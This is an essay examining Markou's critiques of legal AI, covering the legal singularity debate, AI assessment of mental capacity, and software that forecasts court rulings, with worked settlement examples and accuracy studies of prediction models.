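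The article came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and this part of it has aged badly. Language models learn through backpropagation to generate language, including language about situations that do not appear in their training data. Given a set of facts and the leading precedents, a model in 2026 can write an argument for either side, explain why an awkward precedent does not apply, and suggest a new legal test. The Uber case is no longer a fair test of this ability, because it is in current models' training data. A better test, close to what Volokh proposed, would use disputes that arose after a model's training ended and ask lawyers to compare its opinions with judges' opinions without knowing which was which.

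Markou has not fully accepted the change. In the 2026 paper on the legal singularity, Markou still calls the gap between correcting past errors and extending precedent "not a technical lag but a difference of operation". But the paper ends by granting that defenders of the legal singularity are "probably right in some form" when they say that today's technical limits are temporary, which fits the evidence better than the earlier claim.

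The point about reflexivity holds even if the software improves. If a model suggests a new test for when a driver is working, the test becomes law only when a court or legislature adopts it, but the same is true of a test suggested by a law professor. The model lacks authority, and a legislature could give it some. Whether the legislature should do so is a political question that benchmark scores cannot settle.

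### Alarie's response and Markou's answer

Alarie and Abdi Aidid responded to their critics in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. According to Alschner's review, they start from the premise that legal systems are failing, since even in the richest countries access to justice is "an aspiration rather than a reality".

By Markou's account, Aidid and Alarie accuse the critics of defending complexity for its own sake. Deakin and Markou had described legal reasoning as a form of experimentation, and Aidid and Alarie object that the experiments are performed on real litigants. They also cite studies of how American federal courts decide whether companies have misclassified their workers, which they say show that ordinary legal reasoning produces predictable injustice, particularly for women and people of colour. This reply is strong because it concerns the task that Markou and Deakin chose as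 their example. Aidid and Alarie also reply that software would use the same established rules and facts as lawyers do, but this is weaker because in the Uber case there was no established rule about when an app driver was working.

Markou complains that Aidid and Alarie wrongly group Deakin and Markou with critics who believe law has some unquantifiable essence. The complaint is fair for *Ex Machina Lex*, which argues about how courts make and revise categories. But Markou is partly to blame for the misunderstanding. Markou had described the Leverhulme project in terms of a possible "irreducible quality" in legal concepts, and the opening chapter of the 2020 book also relies on meanings that mathematics may be unable to capture.

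Markou's new argument is that even a perfectly accurate system would replace law with something else while keeping law's vocabulary, so it does not depend on any limit to what computers can do. Markou calls this result "engineered autopoiesis". On Markou's account, law needs time to keep its rules open to challenge, and constant prediction and immediate enforcement would remove that time. Discretion would move to the people who choose the data, set the thresholds and decide what counts as an exception, rather than disappear as the system's supporters hope. In the employment example, a driver could appeal against a ruling but would find it much harder to challenge a developer's decision about which facts to record.

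Markou therefore proposes six design principles, including public scrutiny of such choices and a deliberate delay between detecting a breach and enforcing the rule. The most concrete idea is a "right to a second system". Someone who challenges an automated decision could have it reviewed by a different system under a different institution, because running the same model again would be "a loop" rather than an appeal.

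These are sensible safeguards, but they do little for people who cannot afford to go to court now. Markou accepts that existing courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but argues that access to the contracts and committees behind legal software is even more unequal. These are different kinds of access. A driver with a claim for unpaid wages mainly needs an affordable and reasonably fair decision, and may never want a say in how the government buys software. Markou admits that the second system would also cost more than an internal appeal, and the paper does not explain how to make ordinary courts cheaper.

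## Two legal tasks examined: assessing mental capacity and predicting rulings

Markou's work with Deakin is about law in general, but two other works by Markou are each about a single task that software might take over. A chapter written with Lily Hands of Cambridge, in *Is Law Computable?*, is about assessing whether people can make decisions for themselves. A 2026 article is about legal outcome prediction, the forecasting of court rulings.

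### Mental capacity as a "red line"

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows people in England and Wales to make a decision for someone who lacks the capacity to make it, such as whether to have an operation or sell a house. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the test, people lack capacity if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Failing any one of these is enough, but the cause must be an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The law presumes that people have capacity, and anyone who says otherwise must prove it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* describes a case in which nearly all the assessors thought a woman's mind was impaired, but none could reach a diagnosis. The judge held that the Act did not require one, so software could not assess capacity just by looking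 for a diagnosis in the medical record.

Suppose a patient refuses to let surgeons amputate an infected foot. A program could explain the operation and ask questions to check that the patient understood and remembered the explanation. It would be harder to tell whether the patient can "use or weigh" the information. Some people would rather risk death than lose a foot, while others refuse because a delusion stops them believing that the foot is infected. The Act says that an unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity, so the program could not just compare the patient's choice with what most people would choose. A model trained on past assessments might also learn to treat refusal as a sign of incapacity, because doctors have less reason to question the capacity of patients who agree with them.

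In *Capacitas Ex Machina*, Markou and Hands (2020) argue that assessing mental capacity should be a "Red Line" for AI rather than a benchmark. According to the abstract, they support this with a history of computers in medicine, from expert systems to brain scans and automated detection of mental states. They also draw on Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who argued in 1976 that there are some things computers ought not to do even if they can. But they also write in the abstract that computational reasoning should have a role in capacity decisions, so the line presumably falls between helping a human assessor and replacing one.

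The drawbacks of the red line depend on how well people assess capacity. The Oxford researchers describe the typical assessment as a short interview with no standard format, and say that assessments vary widely and often fail to follow the Act. They are developing an app to standardise and document the process, which Markou and Hands could probably accept if a person still made the decision. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* is more favourable to AI. It cites a study in which software that read patients' faces after surgery gave exactly the right pain score in 53% of cases, against 14.9% for nurses. Pain scores can be checked against what patients say they feel, but a capacity assessment can only be checked against the opinion of another assessor or a judge. Software would still be useful as a second opinion if it agreed with experienced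 judges more often than hospital staff do.

### The argument of *Judged in Advance*

In *Judged in Advance*, Markou argues that the main problem with forecasting systems is about time, according to the abstract published by Legal Theory Blog. People usually evaluate these systems for accuracy and bias. The argument begins with three legal philosophers who disagreed about what law is. Hart saw it as a system of rules that officials accept as binding. Lon Fuller thought that rules had to meet certain standards to count as law, such as being public and not applying to the past. Ronald Dworkin thought that judges should interpret earlier decisions in the light of the best principles that fit them. Markou reads all three as assuming that people act first and a court judges them later, and that the court gives public reasons that settle what the law meant.

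Markou describes legal freedom as the "space in which one acts first and is judged later". Legal outcome prediction reverses this order. Once lawyers and clients use forecasts to choose cases, settle them and plan strategy, the forecast takes effect before any judgment, and "expectation management" replaces the giving of reasons. Markou sees this as a loss of legal freedom. Better software would not solve the problem, and might make it worse by giving people more reason to rely on the forecasts.

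An invented example shows how this could happen. A dismissed warehouse worker claims £40,000 from a former employer, and each side would have to spend £5,000 on a tribunal hearing. Both sides use the same software, which gives the worker a 30% chance of winning. On average, a hearing would bring the worker £12,000, or £7,000 after costs, and would cost the employer £17,000, including costs. Any payment between £7,000 and £17,000 is better for both than a hearing, so they settle for £12,000.

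If the software is right about the odds and a hundred such workers settle on these terms, they will together receive £1.2 million, the same total that the thirty winners would have received if every case had gone to a hearing. But no tribunal will have decided whether any of the dismissals was unfair, and other workers and employers will have no ruling to learn from.

Markou also says that some recent scholars embrace algorithmic adjudication as the endpoint of textualism, the view that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words. Markou takes this as confirmation of where the law is heading, but it is weak evidence because legal scholars recommend many things that courts never adopt.

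### What changes when software makes the forecast

If a lawyer had estimated the worker's chances at 30% without software, the settlement would have been the same. Lawyers have always made such estimates, and in 1897 Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Markou therefore needs to show that using software makes a difference.

One difference is that lawyers rarely give a bare prediction of a win or a loss, as Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. Lawyers also warn that the law might change or that the court might not believe the client, and they can help to change the law by arguing for a new reading of it. A client who sees only "30%" learns none of this, although a current language model could also give the warnings.

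A bigger difference is that software can remove disagreement. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that disputes go to trial when the two sides' estimates differ by more than they would save by settling. If the warehouse worker had put the chance of winning at 60%, he or she would have expected a hearing to bring £19,000 after costs. The employer, still expecting 30%, would have paid no more than £17,000 to settle, so the case would have gone to the tribunal. A forecast that both sides trusted would have prevented that hearing. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) cites an experiment in which forecasts brought people's expectations closer together.

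This would speed up a selection that already happens. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee say that nearly all models of litigation and a large body of evidence support Priest and Klein's basic point that the cases courts hear are not a random sample of disputes. Courts have never given reasons in most disputes, so Markou's complaint is partly about how many more would end without a court's reasons.

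Software could also leave one side much better informed than the other. If the employer alone had the software, and it estimated the worker's chance of winning at 60%, the employer would expect a hearing to cost £29,000. A worker who guessed 30% might still accept £10,000. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) describes a similar gap between lawyers and judges. Large law firms are investing heavily in AI while courts lack the budget, and there is far more public material about each Supreme Court justice than about most of the advocates who appear there. But Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, think forecasts could narrow the information gaps between litigants. That would require the weaker side to have the forecasts too.

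A worker offered a settlement can refuse it and insist on a hearing, but may not have that choice if law firms turn the claim away. If every firm that charges only when it wins used the same software and rejected claims with less than a 50% chance of success, a worker with a 30% chance and no savings might never find a lawyer, and could not appeal against the forecast. The forecast would then work like a judgment without reasons. Firms already turn away weak claims, but their lawyers disagree about which claims are weak, so a worker can try another firm.

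### How well software predicts courts

How far people rely on forecasts should depend on how accurate they are, and much of the early research exaggerated their accuracy. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12, about 7%, used suitable data. Most of the papers took the facts of each case from the final judgment, which isn't available to anyone advising a client before the hearing. Judges write their account of the facts after hearing the evidence and choose facts that matter to their decision, so a model can pick up hints of the result from it.

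Medvedeva and McBride cite an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights that shows how much the source of the facts matters. The best model scored 0.92 out of 1 when it used facts from final judgments, but 0.64 when it used facts the court had published before deciding. The measure penalises both false alarms and misses. A related risk is that a model learns superficial clues instead of anything about the merits. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines this risk in a study of UK employment tribunals.

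Lera and colleagues avoided the problem by using only what was on the record at each stage of a case. They collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states and trained a model on the earliest 80%. They tested it on the rest by forecasting after each filing whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The model was right 61% of the time. Always guessing that the plaintiff would lose would have been right in about 44% of cases. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95–97% of the time.

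So software can already identify some near-certain cases, but much ordinary litigation remains uncertain. Lera and colleagues found that, after allowing for the length of the case, forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew. They also found that settlement was most common in cases of intermediate predictability. This does not refute the idea that confident forecasts produce settlements, because a high predicted chance that a judge will dismiss a case means, almost by definition, a low predicted chance that it will settle. The parties also did not have the model's forecasts, so the study cannot show how they would have used them.

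Stiglitz tested a model on the US Supreme Court, which hears fewer and harder cases. He trained an open-weight language model on about a thousand decisions from the 2010 to 2023 terms, using briefs, lower court rulings and transcripts of oral argument. The model then predicted each justice's vote in the 2024 term, and a simulation combined the predicted votes into a forecast for each case.

| Forecast for the 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
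|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same design without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Crowd of human forecasters | 81% | 76% |
| Always guessing that the court will reverse | 65% | 73% |

The model predicted more case outcomes correctly than the crowd, even though the human forecasters could read commentary and wait until just before the decision. But the test covered only 56 cases, so the model led the crowd by about three cases and a strategy of always guessing "reverse" by five. Without the oral argument transcripts, it did slightly worse than always guessing "reverse". The forecast therefore became useful only after oral argument, when the parties had already paid for most of the litigation.

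In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on every case argued in the following term. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the court's usual ideological pattern, which a model can follow without analysing the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

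A forecast based on ideology may be good enough for a client deciding whether to settle. But it doesn't show which legal argument might succeed, and a client who relied on it could give up a case that a court would have decided on a technical point.

### Whether courts should limit prediction

Stiglitz draws almost the opposite lesson from Hart and Fuller, two of Markou's three philosophers. Both thought law should guide conduct, and people can follow the law only if they can tell in advance what it requires. An employer who learns beforehand that a dismissal would probably be unlawful can decide against it, and the worker keeps the job without needing a tribunal. Markou's account of freedom leaves out this benefit of knowing in advance, and being able to act first and face judgment later is worth less to people who cannot tell what the judgment will be.

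But Stiglitz shares some of Markou's worries. Courts can revise old rules only if someone brings a case that seems likely to fail. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in 1954. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that the justices were ready to rule that way, and Stiglitz thinks a model trained on earlier rulings would probably have predicted defeat. More settlements would also leave fewer published reasons for later courts and models to learn from. Judges might defer to forecasts too, and Chief Justice John Roberts has said that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

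Stiglitz concludes that the best amount of prediction lies between none and total, and suggests that courts adjust it by controlling what data they release. Some American appeal courts name the judges in a case only on the morning of the argument, while one names them about two months earlier, partly to encourage settlement. Courts could also leave opinions unsigned or not publish dissents, as the Court of Justice of the European Union does.

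Naming judges later would do the public little harm, but it would have no effect at the Supreme Court, where all the justices normally sit. The other measures would hide part of the public reasoning that Markou wants to protect and make forecasts worse for everyone, including workers deciding whether to accept an offer. Public funding for test cases would more directly keep new questions coming to court, since a claimant with a 30% chance of winning could then afford to bring a case that might change the law.
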